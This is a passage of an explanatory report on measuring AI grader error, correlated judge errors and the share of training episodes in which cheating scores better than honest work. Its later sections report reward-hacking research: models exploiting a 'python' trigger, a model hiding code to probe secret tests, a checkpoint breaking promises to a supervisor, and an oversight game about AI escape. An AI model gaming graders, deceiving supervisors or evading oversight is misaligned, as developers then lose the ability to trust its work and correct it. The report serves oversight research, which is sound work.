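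The weak point is the assumption that raters err independently, meaning that once we know whether an output is right, one rater's error makes another's no more likely. This assumption fails if some wrong outputs are more convincing than others. In the example with three raters, the agreement figures would be the same if rater 3 were always right and raters 1 and 2 were each wrong on 26% of outputs, including 17% that both got wrong. The calculation can therefore rank a specialist who alone notices a subtle flaw as the least reliable rater.

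### Dropping the independence assumption

In *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026) worked out what can be learned from AI models' votes about how common something is, such as the share of responses that are toxic, if the models' errors may depend on one another in any way. Without further assumptions, any share from zero to 100% fits any set of votes.

The votes alone can't determine what share of responses are toxic. Suppose the true labels were unrelated to the votes, as if someone had chosen them by tossing a weighted coin. Toxic and harmless responses would then receive the same mix of votes whatever the coin's weighting, so the votes would be consistent with any share of toxic responses. Assuming that toxic responses get at least as many "toxic" votes as harmless ones doesn't help, because they could still get equally many. A rater's false acceptance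 and false rejection rates depend on the same hidden labels, so the votes alone can't determine those either.

Chen and colleagues use an example of 1,000 responses that experts had labelled, 65% of them as toxic. Three older models, GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 2, also labelled each response. The researchers report how often each combination of votes occurred, which is enough to run the Dawid-Skene calculation and compare its results with the experts' labels. A false acceptance here is a toxic response that a model failed to flag.

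| | False acceptance rate estimated from votes alone | False acceptance rate according to the experts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 3% | 20.5% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 13% | 33.8% |
| Claude 2 | 57% | 65.5% |

The calculation also estimates that 51% of responses are toxic, instead of 65%. The error arises because the models often missed the same toxic responses. All three failed to flag 14.2% of them, about three times the 4.5% expected if their errors were independent. When no model flags a response, the calculation treats it as almost certainly harmless. The estimates still reproduce the observed votes exactly, so checking how well they fit the votes would not have revealed the error.

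Verified labels narrow the possible range for the share of responses that are toxic. According to the experts' labels, GPT-4 flags 79.5% of toxic responses and clears 87.1% of harmless ones. It flagged 56.2% of all responses. If it flags at least 79.5% of toxic responses, the toxic share can't exceed 0.562/0.795, or 70.7%, because GPT-4 would then have flagged more than it did. If it clears at least 87.1% of harmless responses, the toxic share must similarly be at least (0.562 + 0.871 − 1)/0.871, or 49.7%. The range therefore shrinks from 0–100% to 49.7–70.7%, or to 46.8–74.4% after allowing for sampling error in the verified labels.

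The range is still wide because Chen and colleagues assume only that GPT-4 is at least this accurate. If we treat the two rates as exact, the correction from the first section gives 65%. The experts' labels already show that 65% of these responses are toxic, so the bounds are more useful for a new batch that nobody has labelled, provided that GPT-4 is at least as accurate on that batch.

The same verified labels also give an upper bound on the error rates. GPT-4 missed 20.5% of toxic responses in the sample, and the conservative upper bound on its miss rate is 24.5%. Planted flaws can supply some of these labels for work with no known answers.

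It also helps to record how each rater voted. If Chen and colleagues had kept only the number of "toxic" votes for each response, the range before allowing for sampling error would have been 34.8–73.1%, nearly twice as wide. A count gives Claude 2's vote as much weight as GPT-4's, although Claude 2 agreed with the experts on only 53% of responses and GPT-4 on 82%.

### How often AI judges err together

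Adding more judges does little if they make the same mistakes. A standard formula converts *k* judges, with an average correlation of *r* between their errors, into an equivalent number of independent judges:

effective number = *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

The effective number of judges is the number of independent votes whose average would be as variable as the average of the judges' actual votes. If the average correlation between pairs of judges' votes is *r*, and *r* is positive, the effective number cannot exceed 1/*r*, however many judges there are.

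In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven families. Each model judged whether the first sentence in each of 1,000 pairs implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The reference answer was the majority verdict of 100 people. The average correlation between judges was 0.39, so the nine were worth about 2.2 independent judges.

All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. They all gave the same answer on 319 pairs, and that answer was wrong on 29 of them. Their majority vote was right 72% of the time, almost exactly as often as the best single model, while independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have reached about 94%. Kohli also tried the Dawid-Skene method and votes weighted by accuracy, but these closed at most 11% of the gap on any of the four datasets tested.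 People often disagreed about these sentences too, so some of the models' errors may be defensible readings.

Better models can share even more of their errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), Hossain, Yousefi and Lim tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of responses in which the better one was known. Each model picked the better response 91% to 93% of the time, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56. They erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. The correlation was only 0.20 among five weaker open-weight models, which anyone can download.

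Two judges that are each wrong 8% of the time, and whose errors have a correlation of 0.56, agree on about 93.5% of pairs. The formula for independent errors would estimate from that agreement an error rate of 3.4%, less than half the true rate.

Strong and weak models shared few errors, with an average correlation of 0.07. Adding the five open-weight judges to the six frontier ones doubled the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8 and raised the accuracy of the majority vote from 90% to 91.5%. But GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 reached 93.3% on their own, so a more independent panel isn't always more accurate. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to measure shared errors before interpreting a consensus.

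Investigators can also detect some errors by asking the same judge twice. If a judge changes its verdict when someone swaps the order of two answers, one of its verdicts must be wrong. In *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026) combined this kind of instability with signs of uncertainty and disagreement into a risk score that needs no known answers. Across five benchmarks, majority verdicts from panels of judges were wrong about 27% of the time on average. Among the half with the lowest risk scores, about 15% were wrong.

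The score can also flag a unanimous verdict as risky. In one comparison of two chatbot replies, every judge on the panel chose the same reply, which was wrong according to the reference answer, but the verdict was unusually sensitive to changes in how the question was presented. The risk score would still be low for an error that all the judges make confidently, regardless of order or instructions.

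Those stable, shared errors are also the most useful to a model in training. If each output goes to a randomly chosen rater, exploiting a false belief that only one rater holds earns reward only when that rater is chosen, while exploiting one that they all hold earns reward every time. Disagreement reveals only the errors that raters don't share, so high agreement is poor evidence that divergent episodes are rare.

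### Experts who agreed and did no better than chance

Sometimes the answer becomes known later. In an A/B test, a company randomly shows each visitor to its website one of two versions of a page and counts how many visitors to each version go on to do something, such as buy a product. The result can serve as a reference standard for grading experts' predictions of which version will win, because it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the page.

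In *The Judge Knows When It Knows*, Dooskin (2026) asked 15 practitioners to do this for 50 past tests. All 15 had run A/B tests for at least two years, and none had studied the catalogue the tests came from. Each version had won half of the tests. The practitioners skipped any test they recognised and gave 740 answers.

The 15 raters were right 48.5% of the time. Kappa between their answers and the real results was −0.03 (95% confidence interval −0.24 to 0.17). Their majority vote picked the winner in 24 of the 50 tests. Even their confident answers were right only 49.3% of the time.

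Yet the practitioners agreed with one another much more than chance would explain, with an average kappa of 0.53. If each chose the two versions about equally often, two of them would agree on roughly 76% of tests on average. The formula for independent errors would then put their error rate at about 14%, but the actual rate was 51.5%. Dooskin estimates that the 15 experts were equivalent to about 1.8 independent ones, and attributes this to shared professional beliefs about which designs work.

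With only 50 tests, the result is imprecise. The interval for kappa corresponds to an accuracy of roughly 38% to 58%, so the practitioners may have had some skill. Recruiting more practitioners would hardly narrow the interval, because they would judge the same 50 tests and probably share the same beliefs.

Dooskin works for Squoosh, a company that sells AI predictions of A/B tests, and declares this conflict of interest. A finding that human experts do no better than chance makes the company's product look better. But the paper also reports that its own AI judge, when it had to answer every question, showed no clear skill on tests with statistically significant results.

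The task was also to predict how strangers would behave from pictures of two web pages, which may not contain enough information for anyone to do that well. The result shows that qualified people can agree strongly without being accurate. It doesn't suggest that experts check proofs no better than chance, because a mathematician checking a proof has the whole argument on the page.

Delayed outcomes could serve as a reference for other work that nobody can judge at the time, such as forecasts, business plans or proposed experiments. But they can be wrong too, since a bad plan can succeed by luck. In the catalogue that Dooskin used, 148 of the 336 tests with a recorded winner had statistically insignificant results, and the study of practitioners excluded those tests. Outcomes may also come too late to use as a reward in training, and they exist only for plans that someone has carried out.

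### Agreement on advanced work

Most professional work never gets such a clear result. OpenAI's GDPval, a benchmark of tasks from 44 occupations, relies on expert opinion instead. The tasks, which include legal, financial and engineering work, take a professional about seven hours on average. Experts in each occupation compare a model's work with a human professional's without being told which is which. Each comparison takes over an hour.

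*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) reports 70.8% average agreement between two experts, and 65.7% agreement between the experts and an automated grader based on GPT-5. Both figures include partial agreement, because the experts could declare a tie. A preference for the model's work scores 1, a tie 0.5 and a preference for the human's work 0. Agreement is one minus the distance between two scores, so a tie paired with a preference for either side counts as half an agreement.

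The formula for independent errors doesn't apply to such scores, but a version of the floor does. If every comparison has a correct score, the two experts' distances from it add up to at least the distance between their scores. Their average distance from the correct score is therefore at least 0.146, or about 29% of the distance between a tie and a win.

Both kinds of agreement were highest for the less capable models. Patwardhan and colleagues attribute this to weaker models' work being easier to tell apart from a professional's and less likely to be preferred. We would also expect this pattern if experts became less able to judge the work as models improved, but the first explanation is simpler.

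When graders compare two pieces of work of similar quality, they can agree less often even if they are as good at grading as before. Suppose graders choose wrongly in 10% of clear cases and 40% of close ones, independently of each other. Two graders then agree on 82% of clear cases and 52% of close ones. If a better model reduces the share of clear cases from 80% to 40%, overall agreement falls from 76% to 64%. The additional mistakes may not matter much, because they mostly involve work of similar quality. To show that graders are missing more serious errors, an investigator would have to check the work itself.

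Experts agreed even less about AI-written research. Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *The Alien Space of Science*, had an automated system develop research ideas, run small experiments and write reports. GPT-5.5 then judged which of two reports was better. To check its judgments, the researchers recruited 50 people online who had a graduate degree and a background in computer science or AI. Each person compared one of ten pairs of reports, with five people assigned to each pair.

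Two experts who judged the same pair agreed 58% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. If one report in each pair was really better, the experts' average error rate was at least 21%, or 30% if their errors were independent. GPT-5.5 agreed with individual experts 68% of the time and matched the majority's choice on eight of the ten pairs. The 95% confidence interval for the 68% runs from 54% to 80%, so GPT-5.5's apparent advantage over the experts may be due to chance.

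Even a real advantage would not show that GPT-5.5 judges research better than an expert, because any judge that usually sides with the majority will agree with individual experts more often than they agree with one another. Here, a judge that always sided with the majority would have agreed with individual experts between 72% and 78% of the time, depending on how the votes were split. Artiles and colleagues conclude that the judge tracks expert opinion, which is reasonable for such a small sample. But the A/B tests show that we can't assume expert opinion tracks the quality of the research.

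### Facts and taste

The lower bound on the error rate depends on one of two opposite verdicts being wrong. That is true when graders check whether a spreadsheet adds up, but two competent graders can disagree about which of two sound reports reads better without either making a mistake.

The experts in GDPval's comparisons considered correctness, but also structure, style, format and appearance. GPT-5 did especially well on accuracy, and Claude Opus 4.1 on appearance, such as the layout of slides. An expert who cares most about calculations and one who cares most about presentation could agree on every fact about two pieces of work and still prefer different ones. Differences in taste may also partly explain why maintainers in METR's study rejected almost a third of human-written patches that their projects had already merged.

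Narrower questions help separate disagreements about facts from other disagreements. "Is the total on page three correct?" has one right answer, but "Which report is better?" may not. Investigators can also ask graders for their reasons. Patwardhan and colleagues did this and sorted experts' reasons for preferring the human's work. GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting, whereas other companies' models most often lost because they had not followed the instructions. Sorting reasons in the same way could show which disagreements between graders are about facts.

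Another way to tell whether graders disagree about a fact or a matter of taste is to show them evidence. A grader who accepted a wrong total will probably change their mind when someone redoes the sum, but a grader who prefers tables to paragraphs may keep that preference whatever the argument. This test works only if the graders can follow the evidence, so when the work is beyond all of them, a factual dispute can last as long as a difference in taste.

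Graders' taste can still affect what a model learns. If most graders prefer a well-formatted report with a wrong total to a plain one with the right total, a model gets more reward for working on the layout than for checking the sum. Preferring good layout is not an error in itself, but the episode is still divergent if an aligned model would have checked the sum.

Sorting disagreements by cause can considerably reduce the minimum error rate they imply. Suppose two graders disagree on 29% of outputs, and their reasons show that they dispute a fact in 10% of outputs and differ only over presentation in the other 19%. Their average rate of factual error is then at least 5%, not 14.5%. The true rate is higher if they share factual errors, or if one of them missed a factual error that neither mentioned because they had already chosen their grades based on layout.

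## Whether measured error rates hold for stronger models and real training runs

An error rate measured on one model's outputs is useful for the next model only if the grader errs about as often on the new outputs. The standard way of correcting a grader's scores assumes this.

### Correcting a pass rate

The correction given earlier is called the Rogan-Gladen correction, after the researchers who published it in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. If *p* is the observed pass rate, *f* the false acceptance rate and *r* the false rejection rate, then:

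true rate = (*p* − *f*)/(1 − *r* − *f*)

Suppose a grader passes 66% of a model's outputs, and *f* was 30% and *r* was 10% in earlier tests. The estimated share of correct outputs is (0.66 − 0.30)/(1 − 0.10 − 0.30) = 0.36/0.60, or 60%.

The denominator measures how much the verdict depends on whether the work is right. If *f* were 60% and *r* 30%, the denominator would be 0.1, so a one-point error in the pass rate would move the estimate by ten points. If the denominator is zero, the grader passes right and wrong work equally often, and no correction is possible.

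The two error rates are also estimates. Suppose the grader has marked 10,000 outputs, and people have checked a separate random sample of 200 to measure its error rates. The corrected figure then has a standard error of about 4.4 percentage points. The share of correct outputs among the 200 has a standard error of only 3.5 points, so the developer would get a more precise estimate by ignoring the grader.

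Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compare the Rogan-Gladen correction with prediction-powered inference, which takes the grader's pass rate on the large set and subtracts the amount by which the grader overrated the checked sample. If the grader passed 66% of the sample and people passed 60%, it subtracts six points. In the example, this reduces the standard error to about 3.0 points, or 2.7 with the best weighting of the grader's verdicts. They prove that prediction-powered inference is more precise than the correction in large samples.

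Uncertainty about a grader's error rates also makes it harder to certify a model. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test that allows for this uncertainty when checking whether a model's failure rate is below a set limit. With the same grader, a limit of 25% and 10,000 graded outputs, a developer who knew the error rates exactly could certify the model with 95% confidence if its corrected failure rate was below about 24%. A developer who had estimated the error rates from 100 outputs, 25 of which were wrong, would need a corrected failure rate below about 15%.

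### When errors depend on whose work is graded

A judge grades an AI agent by reading its trajectory, the record of the actions it took on a task. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, worked out what happens when someone measures a judge's error rates once and uses them to correct every agent's score. Some agents produce longer or more complicated trajectories, which the judge may misread more often even if the agent's identity is hidden.

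Let *r*₀ and *f*₀ be the rates measured earlier, *r* and *f* the actual rates for this agent, and *t* the agent's true success rate. With plenty of data, the corrected score is wrong by:

[*t*(*r*₀ − *r*) + (1 − *t*)(*f* − *f*₀)]/(1 − *r*₀ − *f*₀)

Suppose the judge's error rates in the example above are correct for an agent that succeeds 60% of the time. A second agent succeeds 70% of the time, but its trajectories are long and the judge fails 25% of its successes instead of 10%. The judge passes 61.5% of the second agent's work, which the correction turns into 52.5%, so the better agent appears to be worse.

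Differences this large appear in an analysis, cited by Ameur and colleagues, of AgentRewardBench, a collection of expert-labelled web-browsing trajectories. Three AI judges wrongly failed 12% to 16% of the successful trajectories in the shortest third, but 52% to 82% in the longest group. Correcting each agent's score with error rates measured on the other agents produced errors ranging from −18.6 to +9.7 points. Ameur and colleagues did not rerun the analysis, and they caution that it doesn't show that length itself causes the errors. Long trajectories may also come from harder tasks.

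In a test on four agents with partly simulated data, the correction was off by up to 24.5 points and never ranked all four agents correctly in 250 trials, even with exact average error rates from the calibration data. Its 95% confidence intervals contained the true success rate only 1.6% of the time.

One remedy is to measure error rates separately for each kind of trajectory, but this takes many labels. Ameur and colleagues divided trajectories into 48 kinds by length, type of task and use of tools. With 600 labelled trajectories, only 21% of the new agent's work fell into kinds with enough labels. With 4,800, the figure was 80%, and the corrected scores were still off by 7.7 points on average. Having people check a random 12% of the new agent's trajectories reduced the average error to about 2 points. Taking the majority vote of repeated judgments by the same judge is not a reliable fix,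 because where the judge is usually wrong, the majority is wrong even more often.

The random check requires people who can tell whether the work is right. For work that no expert can judge, developers can only assume that previously measured error rates still hold or extrapolate from how those rates have changed.

Testing judges on old outputs may show which judge is better without showing how often it will be wrong about new ones. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) tested seven AI judges and repeated part of the test with material from a second model. One set of cases written by Claude was up to 40 points harder for the judges than equally subtle cases from the other model, but the ranking of the judges held under four of the five conditions that could be compared.

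### The same graders and stronger models

Researchers can test whether error rises with the capability gap by keeping the grader the same and changing the model it grades. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) did this in *Variation in Verification* with 15 models, from one with 2 billion parameters to GPT-4o. Each model answered questions in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, then judged answers from all 15 without seeing the answer key. Where possible, the researchers used four right and four wrong answers from each model to each question, so that a strong model's high accuracy would not hide the judges' mistakes.

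The judges caught far fewer wrong answers from strong models than from weak ones, and accepted right answers only slightly more often. This reduced the advantage of a better model. After GPT-4o filtered out the answers it marked as wrong, the difference in accuracy between the 9-billion-parameter and 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models shrank by 76%.

Gupta and Joshi's survey cites an especially large change. As the model producing the answers became stronger, the share of wrong answers that one AI verifier caught fell from 68% to 17%, so its false acceptance rate rose from 32% to 83%.

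Zhou and colleagues found no clear relationship between a question's difficulty and how often judges caught wrong answers to it. This suggests that judges would not miss more of strong models' mistakes merely because those mistakes were on harder questions. Difficulty mostly affected right answers, which judges accepted more often on easy questions. In the case Gupta and Joshi cite, the verifier rejected 49% of right answers to the hardest quarter of the questions and 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter.

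Faulty answer keys could explain part of the trend, because they can make a judge look more lenient as models improve, as in the example with faulty software tests. Zhou and colleagues used an AI check to accept right answers that the automatic comparison had rejected, but that wouldn't correct a wrong key. Faulty keys matter more for today's models, which fail less often, than for most models in the study.

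Grading accuracy also depends on the grader's own ability. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) found that AI judges were more accurate on questions they could answer themselves, though those questions may also have been easier to judge. Zhou and colleagues separated questions by difficulty and found that a better judge helped little on easy questions, steadily on medium ones, and on hard ones only above a certain level of ability. Replacing a weak grader with a slightly better one may therefore not help on hard questions, where developers most need better grading.

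Adding more checks has a similar limit. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) treats the false acceptance rate as varying between wrong outputs. Suppose 80% of a model's wrong outputs each have a 20% chance of passing a check, and the other 20% always pass. The average false acceptance rate is 36%. If errors were independent, five checks would let through fewer than 1% of wrong outputs, but here they let through about 20%. The paper therefore recommends measuring false acceptance on the model's own errors instead of planted errors or another model's errors.

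### Games in which stronger models gain little

Stronger models don't always have an advantage over their overseers. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) had AI models play four games in which an overseer tries to stop an attacker from getting away with something. They rated each model separately as an attacker and as an overseer, using the Elo system from chess, in which a player rated 400 points above an opponent is expected to win ten games out of eleven. They then compared these ratings with each model's Chatbot Arena rating, which they used as a measure of general ability.

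The slope is how many points of skill in the game a model gains for each point of general ability. If the attacker's slope is zero, a more capable attacker does no better against the same overseer.

| Game | More capable attacker | More capable overseer |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia: find the player with a secret role | Does better | Improves faster than the attacker |
| Debate: judge two opposing arguments | Little change | Does better |
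| Backdoor Code: find a hidden fault in a program | Does much better | Does slightly better |
| Wargames: stop an AI from escaping in a role-play | Little change | Does better |

Debate gave the most encouraging result on one set of questions, but neither side improved much on another set. One would also expect a flat slope when the debaters are trying to persuade the judge of opposite answers.

The slope in Backdoor Code is steep because more capable attackers were more likely to produce a fault that worked, meaning that the program still passed its tests but gave a wrong answer to an input the attacker chose. Working faults from more capable attackers were no more likely to get past the overseer. In the formula for divergent episodes, capability increased the number of wrong outputs the model could produce (*k*), but not the chance that each would pass (*f*).

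The overseer's chance of winning depends heavily on whether it improves along with the attacker. If the two start evenly matched, each with a slope of 0.5, and only the attacker gains 400 points of general ability, the overseer's chance of winning falls from 50% to 24%. If both gain 400 points, it stays at 50%. Human raters resemble the overseer that doesn't improve, but developers can replace an AI judge with a newer one.

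But a newer AI judge also has to be trustworthy. Engels and colleagues estimated how well oversight could work if a trusted model oversaw a slightly stronger one, which then oversaw a still stronger one, and so on. With a total gap of 400 points between the first and last models, the estimated chance of success was 52% in Debate, where chance alone would give 50%, and 9% to 14% in the other games. The games are simple, and the results don't give false acceptance rates, because losing a game is not the same as accepting a wrong answer.

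Exact checks can also be hard to fool, however capable the model is. Gupta and Joshi report that when rule-based programs compared final answers in mathematics with a key, at least 99% of the answers the programs accepted were right. The programs still rejected many right answers, especially in general science, where they accepted only 35% to 58% of the right answers.

### From fixed tests to training

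Almost all the error rates in Gupta and Joshi's survey come from fixed sets of outputs, but a model's outputs change during training. Gupta and Joshi say that no study has directly measured how often reinforcement learning leads a model to produce errors that its automated verifier accepts. Wen and colleagues measured a related effect in people, whose false acceptance rates rose by 18 to 24 points when models had been trained for approval.

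Experiments with deliberately faulty rewards show why the average error rate can be misleading. In one, researchers reversed the reward on 40% of the questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72% on a mathematics test, compared with 76% when the rewards were correct. In another, the grader passed any answer containing the word "python". The model learned to use the word and solved only 0.6% of the problems, compared with 85.6% with a correct grader.

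The model could learn to use the word "python" because it earned the reward every time, whereas the randomly reversed rewards offered no general trick. When a trigger worked only half the time, the model didn't learn to use it, because solving the problem earned more reward. The damage depended on how much a trigger raised the reward and how often the model used it at the start. The same two factors mattered in Geodesic's simulation of hacking. Random errors can still prevent learning, as they did for another model, Llama-3.1-8B, when 30% of its rewards were reversed.

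Models have also found grading errors that nobody planted. In one run with an AI judge, 94% of the outputs eventually became the phrase "Thought Process:", which the judge tended to accept. In another experiment, five of ten training runs collapsed, mostly into empty answers. A developer would notice an empty answer immediately, but might not notice a well-written wrong one. The collapses show that training finds grading errors, but they don't show that it produces schemers, because these models probably only learned a habit.

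### Giving two copies of a model opposite beliefs

A model that aims for a good grade and one that aims to do what its developers intend behave alike whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a collaboration between OpenAI and Apollo Research, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to tell the two apart. They define reward-seeking as the extent to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards.

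They could have told the model in its instructions what the grader wanted, but it might not have believed them, or might have realised that it was being tested. Instead, they changed its beliefs through further training:

1. They described a fictional world in which the grader prefers one kind of behaviour and another party, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite.
2. A language model turned this description into thousands of news articles, memos, academic papers and other documents, about 4,600 for each party. The documents described what each party rewards but not how AI models behave, so the model in the experiment had no behaviour to copy.
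3. The researchers trained one copy of the model on these documents. They trained another copy on documents in which the two parties' preferences were swapped.
4. They gave both copies the same tasks and measured how far the copies' behaviour differed in the direction of the grader's preference.

The second party is necessary because a model that learns only what the grader likes may infer that users like it too. A change in its behaviour could then be aimed at pleasing either the grader or users.

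They started with questions of coding style that have no right answer, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. They tested four checkpoints, or saved versions, from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that aimed to improve its capabilities and included no safety training. Over the run, the model increasingly sided with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. Its choices between the other parties changed comparatively little. The shift toward the grader was clear on some coding tasks but smaller and less certain on others.

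They then replaced coding style with a choice between honesty and finishing the task. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a file-editing tool, but it could complete the assignment only with that tool. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise, with each figure based on about 300 attempts.

| | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
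|---|---|---|---|
| Early checkpoint | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late checkpoint | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In both cases, the documents said OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite of what the grader rewarded. The late checkpoint already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any of the documents, so believing that the grader rewards finishing the task changed its behaviour little. It kept most of its promises when it believed that the grader rewards honesty. Højmark and colleagues found a similar pattern in a task that pressured the model to falsify reports.

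To check the method, they trained models to please a particular party and tested whether the method could identify that party. It usually could, but on three of the four sets of tasks, a model trained to please users still appeared to favour the grader slightly. They also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat for reward. In one, the average shift towards the grader's preferred coding style rose from 33 points in the original model to 86. In the other, it rose only from 2 points to 15.

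Later checkpoints might have learned the documents better or had more chances to recall them while reasoning. The researchers examined these and other explanations and concluded that none adequately accounted for the change. They acknowledge that the documents could still favour one party in a way they had not considered. Their definition also doesn't distinguish schemers from models that value reward for its own sake.

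### Grader awareness and the GPT-5.6 Sol dispute

Højmark and colleagues also report figures from Anthropic's published system cards, which describe its models' abilities and risks. For Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor that reads the model's internal activity found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, including some where the prompt didn't mention grading and the model didn't write about it.

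Anthropic found that Claude Fable 5's internal activity distinguished easier-to-exploit environments from harder ones, and did so more clearly as training progressed. Suppressing the model's internal representation of the grader changed its behaviour and reduced its reward, which suggests that the representation was helping it score well. However, the representation could have helped the model identify legitimate requirements as well as exploit mistakes.

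METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in its evaluations more often than any other public model it had tested in the same way. In some tasks, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the secret tests. METR uses these evaluations to estimate a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored attempts that involved cheating.

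None of these results measures how often divergent episodes occur in training. Højmark and colleagues created the conflict between grader and developer in every task, so their percentages show only what a model does when the two conflict. A model may also think about its grader and then do honest work, or exploit a grading error out of habit without thinking about the grader. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), the companion post by Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues on OpenAI's blog, similarly describes the 5% figure as evidence of grader awareness, not a direct measurement of reward-seeking. The share of divergent episodes could be higher or lower than 5%.

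METR's result comes from evaluations, not training, and includes only cheating that the model attempted and METR detected. Opportunities to cheat that the model missed would still count as divergent. To count those, a developer could randomly sample training episodes, record how honest work scores in each, and have a strong model search for a wrong output that scores higher. Someone would then have to confirm that any output it found was wrong.

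A study in Gupta and Joshi's survey searched for software patches that were known to be wrong but still passed the tests. On a sample of SWE-bench Verified tasks, an attacker wrote such a patch for 18.4% of tasks in one attempt and for 28.5% with repeated attempts. Calculating the share of divergent episodes would also require knowing whether honest patches failed on the same tasks.

### Measured rates in the divergent-share formula

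The formula for the share of divergent episodes was (1 − *a*) × (1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*), where *a* is the share of episodes in which honest work passes and *f* is the false acceptance rate. Some of its inputs can now come from measurements. A low value for *f* is 2%, the rate at which a mathematical reward model in Gupta and Joshi's survey passed deliberately corrupted answers. A middle value is 30%, which is close to the rate for the programmers in Wen and colleagues' experiment before the model was trained for approval. A high value is 70%, the rate for the evaluators of passages after the model was trained with the general reward.

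The other inputs are invented. The weaker model can find two wrong outputs to try, and the stronger one can find 20. The grader fails 10% of right answers. When an honest model can't do a task, it says so and gets no reward. If it can do 80% of the tasks, it therefore passes on 72% of them.

| | *f* = 2% | *f* = 30% | *f* = 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model, can do 80% of the tasks | 1.1% | 14.3% | 25.5% |
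| Stronger model, same tasks, can do 98% | 3.9% | 11.8% | 11.8% |
| Stronger model, harder tasks, can do 50% | 18.3% | 55.0% | 55.0% |

On the same tasks, the same improvement in the model more than triples the divergent share with the strict grader, slightly reduces it with the middling one, and more than halves it with the lenient one. The strict grader rarely accepts either of the weaker model's two wrong outputs, so the stronger model, with 20 to try, is much more likely to get one accepted. The lenient grader usually accepts one of the two anyway, so greater ability mainly makes honest work fail less often.

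On harder tasks, the share rises with all three graders, by a factor of about 16 with the strict one and about two with the lenient one. Task difficulty therefore matters more than the grader's leniency once *f* is 30% or higher. Raising *f* from 30% to 83% would leave the 55% unchanged. With a strict grader, however, raising *f* from 2% to 6% would increase the share on harder tasks from 18% to 39%.

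False rejection can matter as much as false acceptance. If the middling grader rejected only 1% of right answers instead of 10%, the stronger model's share on the original tasks would be 3%, not 11.8%. The reward model that passed only 2% of corrupted answers also rejected 39% of right ones. Using that 39% rate instead of 10% would raise the 3.9% in the table to 13%. If graders reject 49% of right answers to the hardest questions, as the verifier in Gupta and Joshi's survey did, the 55% would rise to 74%.

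The table also assumes that the grader's verdicts on different wrong outputs are independent. If the grader instead accepted either all wrong outputs on a task or none, then for any value of *f* the divergent share would fall by more than half on the same tasks and roughly double on the harder ones.

The attacks on SWE-bench Verified suggest that real tests are somewhere between these extremes. If each attempt had an independent 18.4% chance of success, two attempts would have succeeded on 33% of tasks, but repeated attempts succeeded on only 28.5%. If the weaker model succeeds as often as the attacker did in one attempt, the stronger model succeeds as often as the attacker did with repeated attempts, and both do equally well where honest work fails, the three divergent shares would be about 5%, 3% and 16%.

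An honest model may also submit wrong work because it believes the work is right. A lenient grader will pass some of it, which leaves fewer episodes where dishonesty would score better than honesty. If the stronger model always submitted such work on the harder tasks, the divergent share under independence would be 40% with *f* at 30%, but 20% with *f* at 70%. A more lenient grader can therefore create fewer divergent episodes while passing more wrong work.
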